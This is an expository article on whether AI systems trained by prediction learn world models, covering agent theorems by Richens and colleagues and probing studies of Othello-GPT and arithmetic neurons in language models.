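# From narrow predictive skill to world models and self-modelling in AI

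## Prediction, world models and the question between them

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal representation of a domain's possible states and how one state leads to the next, in a form that a system can use for more than its original task. Most modern AI systems learn by predicting data, such as the next word of a text or the next move in a game. Researchers disagree about whether this training produces a world model or a large stock of heuristics, which are rules that give right answers on familiar cases without representing whatever produces those cases.

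The usual example of the difference between prediction and a world model comes from astronomy. Early in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found laws that predict where the planets will appear in the sky. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, decades later, predict the same orbits. They also give the force between any two bodies, so they cover the path of a cannonball and the Moon's pull on the tides, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) recounts. The article describes the work of Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher whose group has tried the comparison on a neural network with simulated orbits. Vafa says both men had models that worked very well on one task, and Newton's ideas carried over to new ones.

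Kepler's third law predicts the periods of the planets but fails for the Moon. It relates a planet's period T, the time it takes to go round the Sun once, to its average distance a from the Sun. With T in years and a in multiples of the Earth–Sun distance, the law is T² = a³. Jupiter's distance is 5.2, which correctly gives a period of 11.9 years. The Moon orbits the Earth at a distance of 0.00257, which gives a period of just over an hour, but the real figure is 27 days. Newton's version is T² = 4π²a³/(GM), where G is a constant of nature and M is the mass of the body at the centre. With the Earth's mass as M, it gives the Moon a period of about 27 days. Kepler's formula implicitly includes the Sun's mass, and no amount of data on the planets' periods would have revealed this, because every planet orbits the same Sun.

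### How a network learns to predict

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, and training sets the strengths of those connections. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on such networks, explained the process to the comedian Jon Stewart in October 2025, in an interview transcribed by Singju Post. The strengths start as small random numbers. Given a passage of text, the network turns each word into a pattern of active units, with similar patterns for similar words, such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Later layers combine these patterns, and the last one gives a probability for every word that might come next. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for every connection at once, whether a slightly higher or lower strength would have made the actual next word more probable. The training program shifts each strength a little in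 that direction and repeats the process with more text.

The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct word. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 and 0.05 gives 3.0. The error depends only on this probability, not on how the network computed it, so training keeps whatever internal arrangement reduces the error.

A language model is a network that learns in this way from text. The first and broadest stage, pretraining, uses as much text as researchers can gather, which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with experts' answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, perhaps through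 thousands of steps, a person or computer grades the result, and training makes the steps behind good results more likely. A computer can grade a program by running it. People have to rate most other output, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun explains in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026). Present language models go through all of these stages (Zhu, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), so a finding about a small network that only ever predicted the next item may not hold for them.

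### Why accuracy does not settle it

Suppose a learner sees how far a dropped stone has fallen after one, two and three seconds, with gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared and no air resistance. Two rules fit these data.

| Time t (seconds) | Distance fallen (metres) | Rule A: 5t² | Rule B: 5t³ − 25t² + 55t − 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
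| 4 (not in the training data) | 80 | 80 | 110 |

Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and a new test at the same three times would not distinguish them. They differ by 5(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), which is zero at every training point. Replacing the 5 with any other number also gives a rule that fits perfectly, so there are infinitely many. The learner's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when limited data leave several possible, decides between them. A person immediately prefers Rule A because it is short, but whether a given network does has to be tested by experiment.

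Rule A has a limitation like that of Kepler's laws, because its 5 is about half the strength of gravity on Earth. On the Moon, where gravity is about 1.6 metres per second squared, a stone falls 7.2 metres in three seconds, but Rule A still gives 45. A system that had learned ½gt², with g as a separate quantity, would need only a new value for g.

Real networks do learn the wrong rule. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell (2025) recounts the case of a network that classified skin lesions in photographs as benign or malignant. Rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training photographs, and the network became more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. It did well on photographs similar to those in its training set.

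The more accurate of two systems may not be the one that understands better. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes ½gt², ignoring air friction, and gets 76%. Anyone who thinks understanding consists in performance has to prefer LOOK-UP, while anyone who thinks it depends on what the system contains will prefer EQUATION, because only that program represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues leave the choice open. For most practical purposes, though, the dispute is about something testable. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a “World Model”?* (2025), the question is often whether high performance has any chance of generalising beyond the current test distribution, that is, to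 cases unlike those in the test.

### Four abilities

"World model" has many definitions. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality could try out alternatives before acting (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, 2025). For LeCun, a world model takes a state of the world and an imagined action and returns the next state. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), requires "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of the things in some part of the world. Zhu accepts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

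Mitchell describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT that sorts models by the questions they can be used to answer, which makes these definitions easier to compare. A look-up table covers only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow, as Kepler's laws do. A simulator that includes the forces, as Newton's laws do, can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun became five per cent heavier. A transferable world model is far enough along this scale to be useful for tasks other than the prediction that produced it.

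People often expect three further abilities from a system that understands its subject. Integration means combining knowledge acquired separately or in different domains, and using it consistently. Self-modelling means correctly answering questions about one's own behaviour, however the system arrives at the answers. Assumption testing means seeking evidence that could show a working hypothesis is wrong, and revising the hypothesis if the evidence does show this. Integrated understanding combines all four.

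None of the four guarantees the others. The chess program Stockfish keeps an exact model of the board but cannot answer questions about its own playing style. A simulator built on Newton's laws will keep computing Mercury's orbit with a small error, because it has no procedure for comparing its law of gravity with observations. An online shop's software can test a hypothesis fairly by showing each customer one of two page designs at random and dropping the one that sells less, even though it has no model of why people buy things. The skin-lesion network could come with a table of its measured error rates, and so report correctly how often it fails, while still relying on rulers.

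A model can have all the relevant knowledge and still fail to integrate it. When Marcus asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly answered no and explained the rule. A reader then caught it making that move in an actual game.

The abilities may still help one another. LeCun's account of science involves several of them, since a model predicts the result of an intervention and an experiment then shows whether the prediction was right. But a good score on one ability is at most weak evidence about the others.

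### Where researchers stand

Hinton and Sutskever hold that good enough prediction requires a model of what produces the data. People write about things that happen and about what other people want, so the next word often depends on facts that the preceding words only imply. A predictor can improve up to a point by learning surface patterns, but after that it can improve only by representing those facts. Hinton told CBS News in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately." Hinton also points to a tiny language model from 1985 that stored no sentences but could complete ones it had never seen. According to the abstract of Hinton's June 2025 lecture, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, today's large models descend from it and understand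 language "in much the same way as we do".

The argument depends heavily on the words "really accurately". It is most persuasive for a near-perfect predictor, but every actual predictor is less accurate than that, and heuristics might reach the same level. The blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) replies with an example from human conversation. Its author, a statistician, reports spending much of a typical research meeting doing chatbot-style autocomplete. If people can produce suitable remarks this way, such remarks are weak evidence of understanding.

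In June 2026 Hinton went further, calling the view that chatbots only parrot text "complete nonsense" and arguing that nobody can answer a question without understanding it (quoted in CEO Interviews). Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (2026) reports that he also said today's models are already conscious. That is a separate claim, since a system could have an excellent world model and no experiences.

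Sutskever has moved the other way, at least in emphasis. In an earlier statement that Mitchell quotes, he said that a network trained to predict text learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and of people. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Models, he said, resemble the first student, only more so. Days later he added that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). His earlier and later statements are compatible, because a network can represent a great deal about the world and still fail to use it far from its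 training data.

Marcus thinks that language models mostly collect correlations between bits of language. In classical software, a programmer can point to the place where the program keeps its record of a person or a chessboard. Nobody can do this for a language model, and Marcus attributes the models' invented facts and illegal chess moves to the lack of such a record. He doesn't expect more data to fix this, and argued on Marketplace (December 2025) that humans should program some of the rules of the world into the algorithms. His examples come from models such as o3 and Grok 3, which much stronger ones have replaced. His structural argument doesn't depend on those examples, but a record that no one can point to might still exist, spread across many connections. Marcus himself grants one solid case, a network trained on the board game Othello.

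Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, from February 2025, before the current generation of models, is more cautious. It concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still lacking. Networks trained on narrow domains such as board games and mazes provided some evidence of world models, but also evidence that these networks rely on large "bags of heuristics". Mitchell adds that humans probably use a mixture of abstract models and heuristics. She guesses that people have to form abstract models because their memory, speed and energy are limited and their surroundings keep changing, whereas a network with a vast number of parameters can store a vast number of special rules.

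That guess leads towards a third position, that the outcome depends on the task, the data and the architecture. According to MIT, Vafa and colleagues found that predictive models recovered the true structure of the simplest simulated worlds but did worse as the worlds grew more complex. Theorists have proved that agents competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of their environment, which makes the breadth of the task decisive. The falling stone example shows why data matter too. A measurement at four seconds eliminates Rule B, and measurements from the Moon eliminate every rule without a term for gravity. This third position is the easiest to defend, but it is also the least informative until someone specifies which tasks and which data matter.

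LeCun's objection concerns what a system should predict. He shares the hope that a system can learn the structure of its data by predicting them, and had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before the method succeeded with text. He explains in LeCun and Manyika that video is harder because a language model can give a probability to each of a finite number of words, but no one knows how to do the same for all possible next frames of a video. Most details of those frames are unpredictable anyway. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains one part of a network to turn the input into an abstract representation and another part to predict within that representation, so that the system can drop details it cannot predict. The ideal gas law similarly relates pressure, volume and temperature while ignoring the positions of individual molecules. The main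 technical danger is collapse, in which the first part gives the same output for every input, making prediction trivially easy and the representation worthless.

LeCun is as harsh about language models as Marcus is. In April 2026 he told an audience that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" by manipulating language, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He argues, among other things, that a pure language model cannot plan by working out what each possible action would lead to. The line between language models and models that can do this may not be so sharp. Zhu argues that text is full of actions and their consequences, so next-word training can teach a model which consequences follow from which actions, although nobody designed it for that purpose. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were making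 a related bet in September 2025 that a world model would form by itself given enough video, 3D simulation and other data.

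## When good performance requires a world model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, study neural networks using a walker on a line of numbered positions. On a line of five positions, for example, the walker starts at position 1. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right, and it cannot step off either end. The network sees only the moves so far and has to predict which moves can come next.

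| Position | Legal next moves | Is "left, left" legal? | Is "right, right" legal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | stay, right | no | yes |
| 2 | left, stay, right | no | yes |
| 3 | left, stay, right | yes | yes |
| 4 | left, stay, right | yes | no |
| 5 | left, stay | yes | no |

To predict one step, a predictor only has to distinguish position 1, position 5 and the positions in between, so it can treat 2, 3 and 4 as the same place. If the walker chooses at random among the legal moves, each move has a probability of one third at all three. Predicting two moves requires telling the three apart, because two lefts are impossible from 2 and two rights are impossible from 4. On longer lines, the difference between two positions can take many more moves to appear. With 101 positions, 50 and 51 allow exactly the same sequences for the first 49 moves. At the 50th, a walker that has gone left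 every time can go left again only if it started at 51.

The general principle, from the Myhill–Nerode theorem about formal languages, is that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. A state in this sense is all the information about the past that affects what can come next. For example, "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so the same sequences of moves can follow either.

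In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply this to predictors of any world with finitely many states and fixed rules. They prove that a predictor which identifies exactly the legal next moves after every possible history also generates exactly the legal sequences, because a sequence is legal if each move in it is legal given the moves before. Generating exactly the legal sequences is their definition of recovering the world. Suppose a predictor updates its memory after each move and has the same memory at positions 2 and 3. After another left move, its memory is still the same in both cases, but the walker is now at 1 or 2 and can move left again only from 2, so the predictor will get the legal moves wrong in at least one case.

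Near-perfect prediction guarantees much less. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of the game Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until all of them are full. Their predictor has no information about the board and always gives each column a probability of one seventh. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, it has 1,001 possible heights, and a move there is illegal at only one of them. The share of boards with no full column is therefore (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, and the predictor is right about which moves are legal on all of those boards.

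A network that predicts only legal moves may still not use the full game state on other tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned such networks on new tasks, the networks tended to treat different positions alike if they had the same legal moves.

### What choices between goals reveal

Systems that act face stronger requirements than systems that only predict. Researchers have long disagreed about whether acting well requires a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent can simply react to what it senses, because the world is its own best model. On the other side, the good regulator theorem of 1970 is often cited as proof that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that an optimal controller follows a deterministic rule, which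 could be to do the same thing in every state. They then prove a separate result about agents' knowledge of their environment.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p, the transition probability. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities with limited error.

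A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. Several goals in a row form a sequence, and the depth n is the number of goals in it. An agent can also be given a choice of sequences, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. The agent's failure rate δ is defined relative to the best possible agent. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. If the best agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

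The proof recovers p from the agent's choices. Suppose the floor at position 3 is slippery, so that "right" takes the walker to 4 with probability 0.7. Offer the agent two ways to succeed:

- Begin with action A, then try the step ten times and succeed at most k times.
- Begin with action B, then try the step ten times and succeed more than k times.

The agent must return to position 3 after each attempt and try again, so it cannot improve its odds later. Its first action commits it to one alternative. An ideal agent picks the more likely one, which can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

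| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Ideal choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most k |

The choice switches at k = 7, and dividing by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. This is partly luck, since any p between about 0.65 and 0.74 would give the same switch. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse option whenever that option is at least half as likely as the better one, which is true at k = 6 and k = 7 but not at 5 or 8. Its switch could therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

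In general, the error in the estimate is at most √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). Testing a step N times takes a goal of depth 2N + 1, because each attempt involves getting into position and then landing somewhere, and there is one initial choice. In terms of attempts, the bound is √(p(1 − p)/(N(1 − δ))). For p = 0.7 it gives these values:

| Attempts (depth) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
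| 10 (21) | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 (201) | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 (2,001) | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Ten times as many attempts make the bound about three times tighter. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate needs ten times as many attempts as an ideal agent to get the same bound. But for any fixed δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer. For nearly ideal agents it shrinks faster than the table suggests, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

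The bound is weak for rare events. If an event's probability p is 0.001, an ideal agent tested on 100 attempts could be wrong by 0.003, three times the true value. The agent can treat the event as impossible and lose nothing on these goals.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. Encouragingly, the method worked even though all the agents failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. However, the agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover such a model from behaviour, but not that one forms in an agent built without it.

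### Why short-sighted agents escape

The theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, and a second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows why. Suppose the agent's goals concern only where it will be after its next action. To reach position 4 from position 3, it should choose "right" whether that works 70% of the time or 7%, as long as no other action works better. It needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. The proof also shows that the same choices would be optimal if all actions had identical effects, in which case p could be anything from 0 to 1. So an optimal short-sighted agent's choices put no limit on any single transition probability.

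This result applies to systems that choose actions and doesn't carry over directly to systems that predict the next step. A system that correctly gives the probability of every next state, for every state and action, is a world model by Richens and colleagues' definition. But a language model gives probabilities for the next word, which is an observation, not a state. Different states can have the same probabilities for the next observation, as positions 2, 3 and 4 show.

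### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the proof needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin for every either-or goal already achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and nothing can be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also looser. With p = 0.7, 100 attempts and δ = 0.1, the error bound rises from 0.048 to 0.074.

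Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as a step succeeding r times in a row or failing s times in a row. The error then falls roughly as (log n)/n.

Surprisingly, the extension to partly observed worlds holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. The best strategy is to make the initial choice correctly and then wander at random, since there is no penalty for taking a long time. With a time penalty, the result might fail. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. In that case, when all states look alike, the best behaviour does not depend on the transition probabilities, so no one can recover them from it.

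Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from this more realistic case. He treats goals as bets on future observations and requires good results only on average, not on every goal. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observable behaviour, so transition probabilities generally can't be determined, but the agent must still be able to predict the observations that the bets depend on. Bets at even odds reveal only whether the agent treats an outcome as more or less likely than not, but bets at many different odds reveal the probability itself.

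The five positions also illustrate Nayebi's result about memory. Suppose an agent sees only which moves are legal. After one move right it is at position 2, and after three it is at position 4, but both look the same. Now it has to bet on whether it can move left twice, which is possible from position 4 but not from position 2. If its memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way and will lose one of the bets. To perform well, the agent must therefore distinguish the two histories in memory. If no task depended on the difference, it could safely merge them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also examines what good performance requires of memory, for an agent that observes only its own trajectory.

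### When conditions change

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), is closer to ordinary prediction. It applies to a single decision that does not affect the environment, such as choosing the correct label in classification. According to the theorem, a system must have a causal model to keep deciding well when something in the environment changes and it is told what has changed. A causal model represents which variables influence which others, and how, and so predicts the effects of interventions.

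Correlations alone are not enough to predict the effects of an intervention. Suppose a hospital's records show that 60% of patients have flu, but only 10% of those without a fever do. A system that guesses "no flu" for patients without a fever will usually be right. Then the hospital gives everyone a drug that removes fever, and the system is told about it. If flu causes fever, the flu rate stays at 60%, and the best guess for a patient without a fever becomes "flu". If fever causes flu, the rate falls to 10%, and the best guess stays "no flu". The records fit both causal directions equally well, but a system that guesses correctly after the change must represent the correct one.

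The proof generalises this to different mixtures of changes to the variables, finding the mixtures at which the best decision switches, as it did at k = 7 for the slippery step. If the system decides perfectly under every such mixture, its decisions determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect its success, except in rare, finely tuned cases. If it falls slightly short of perfect, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links and whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after any of these changes.

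Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed conditions than to pursue new goals in a fixed environment. For example, an agent can plan perfectly in a fixed environment if it knows how likely each combination of flu and fever is tomorrow, given today's combination and its action. But if someone may intervene on tomorrow's flu or fever, the agent also needs to know which causes the other.

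However, the 2024 theorem makes the strong assumption that the system can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe. It also shows only what success would require, not that training will provide it. In the hospital example, no amount of extra data from the same records would reveal the causal direction without further assumptions.

### How far the theorems reach

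The 2025 theorem requires one failure rate to hold for every goal it uses, which becomes harder as the goals get longer. Suppose an agent estimates that the slippery step succeeds with probability 0.71, when the true figure is 0.7. With ten attempts, it makes the same choices as an ideal agent. With a million attempts, it will bet on more than 705,000 successes, which almost never happens, so its failure rate on that goal is practically 100%. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that any suboptimal deterministic agent that acts only on its current state and goal will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently deep goal.

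They conclude that real agents have accurate models only of some parts of their world, and propose checking these models one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but with the pen and paper it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The check requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data. Without such a reference, behaviour can be misleading, because Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as good.

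A more basic objection is that the goals in the 2025 proof are close to questions about probabilities. To choose well between "at most seven successes" and "more than seven", an agent has to know roughly how likely a success is, so the theorem's definition of competence may seem to include a world model already. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof uses only a small set of simple goals, and they expect that other kinds of task would also be sufficient. That expectation is plausible but unproven. An agent could be good at booking flights or repairing software and still be unreliable on the kind of goals the proof requires.

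A policy can also contain information that the agent cannot use as a model. For the slippery step, a policy could consist of a table with "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 onwards. Anyone who knows the procedure can read off 0.7, but the agent does not have to represent that number anywhere, and it may be unable to use it to work out how long a trip from position 1 to position 5 will take. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A table would be infeasible for an agent competent at all deep goals because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Such an agent would need something more compact because of limits on memory, not because of the theorem.

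A narrow predictor usually falls outside all of these results. It pursues no goals, so the 2025 theorem doesn't apply to it. High accuracy on familiar data is much weaker than being exactly right after every possible history, or staying accurate after every relevant change. For example, removing the rulers from the photographs could change the skin-lesion network's answers. Language models that follow instructions are closer to the agents in the theorems, since people give them many different goals. But their environment is not finite, fully visible or unchanging. Even if it were, a high success rate on short tasks would not meet the theorems' conditions.

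## What is found inside trained predictors

Ordinary networks rarely meet the theorems' conditions, so researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether it contains a world model. The most studied example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*).

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so whether a move is legal depends on much more than the previous move.

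The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as C5. They included neither the rules nor any depiction of the board. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the network without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

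### Reading the board with a probe

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. After each move, the activity of one layer of Othello-GPT is a list of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues recorded these lists for many positions and labelled each one with the true contents of the board. They trained probes to predict from the 512 numbers whether each square was black, white or empty, leaving Othello-GPT unchanged. They tested the probes on positions the probes had not been trained on.

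For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of computing units, so it can also respond to combinations of numbers. Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer, compared with only 1.7% for the nonlinear probes at the best layer.

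However, a strong probe can compute the answer itself. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains that the network's activity might contain only a compressed copy of the moves so far, from which a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the board. The probe would then score well even if the network had never represented a board. Li and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that the same nonlinear probes got at least 25% of squares wrong on an untrained network. Training had clearly added something useful, but it may have been only a more convenient record of the moves.

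Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely resolved this by labelling discs "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent) instead of black and white. With these labels, linear probes classified about 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with about 75% with the colour labels.

The reason is that colour depends on a combination of two facts:

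| Disc | Player to move | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mine | Black | black |
| mine | White | white |
| yours | Black | white |
| yours | White | black |

Suppose the activity contains a number m, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number t, which is 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A linear probe computes am + bt + c, which must be positive for a black disc and negative for a white one. The two cases with a black disc give a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two cases with a white disc also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions. A nonlinear probe can, because it can in effect multiply m by t, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes were therefore probably computing part of the answer themselves, but only this small last step.

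Mitchell was unimpressed by the nonlinear probes, but the linear result made her rethink her position. It impressed her even more after she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. The finding does not seem to be limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

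### Changing the board inside the network

Even a perfect linear probe shows only that information is present in a network. The network might not use it. In an intervention, researchers test whether it does by changing the internal representation and checking whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

Li and colleagues chose one disc and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified it as the opposite colour. Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they compared these with the network's ten most probable predictions, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method. The weights of a linear probe define "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions in the space of the 512 numbers that represent the network's activity at each layer.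 The researchers added a multiple of one of these directions to the activity at every layer.

| Study | Change to the board | Average errors without intervention | Average errors with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | change a disc, giving a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | change a disc, giving a board that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
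| Nanda and colleagues | change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is the most convincing because no legal sequence of moves leads to those boards, so the network cannot be getting its answers from a remembered or reconstructed game. It must be using the altered board representation, at least in large part.

However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, halfway through a game, the network often correctly identifies all the legal moves at an earlier layer than it does the state of the whole board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and each empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Changing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions at this stage, so it seems to use several mechanisms at once.

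Othello-GPT also represents whether moves are legal, not only the positions on the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained linear probes that could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell apart three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could make. But by move 58 the network gives illegal moves a combined probability of 7.1%. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01% because their figure counts only the most probable move.

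### A board computed by local rules

Othello-GPT cannot track the board the way a person following the game does, by applying the same update after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about one layer per move, and the model has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

In 2024, a group of student researchers looked at how the model computes the state of the board. According to Mitchell, they found many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron, a single computing unit, roughly implements the rule that if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 hold that player's discs. This is often right because the four squares lie in a line. It can be wrong if the move trapped discs in a different direction and left B4 and C4 unchanged, but other neurons together almost always outweigh the mistake.

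Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network works this way. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced the well-explained neurons with the trees' outputs, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing these neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

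Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. A move may be legal because it traps discs along a diagonal, along a row, or both. They switched off the neurons for one such pattern and measured the move's probability. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, it fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of control cases, where a different pattern did. The neurons do what their descriptions suggest, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved, and more than half of the neurons in that layer have no short description yet.

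### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Board games might be a special case, since a network can cover 64 squares with local rules. Arithmetic, by contrast, has a short general method that children learn. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models (Llama 3 in two sizes, Pythia and GPT-J) complete problems such as "226 − 68 =".

Researchers studied how language models do arithmetic by replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity during a different problem, then measuring how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the smaller Llama 3 model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the right answers. Of these neurons, 91% fitted a simple pattern. One neuron, for example, becomes active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that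 range. Others respond to features such as an even first number.

As an invented example of how such rules can combine, suppose that for 226 − 68 one rule adds to the score of answers from 150 to 180, another adds to the score of answers from 130 to 160, and a third adds to the score of answers ending in 8. All three rules add to the score of only one answer, 158, so it scores highest. No single rule can subtract, but together they produce the right answer, and they would also work for a pair of numbers that never appeared in the training data.

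To test whether the models depend on these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. On problems where that type applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell by less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. The problems that the model got wrong had more applicable rule neurons than those it got right, but these neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's score.

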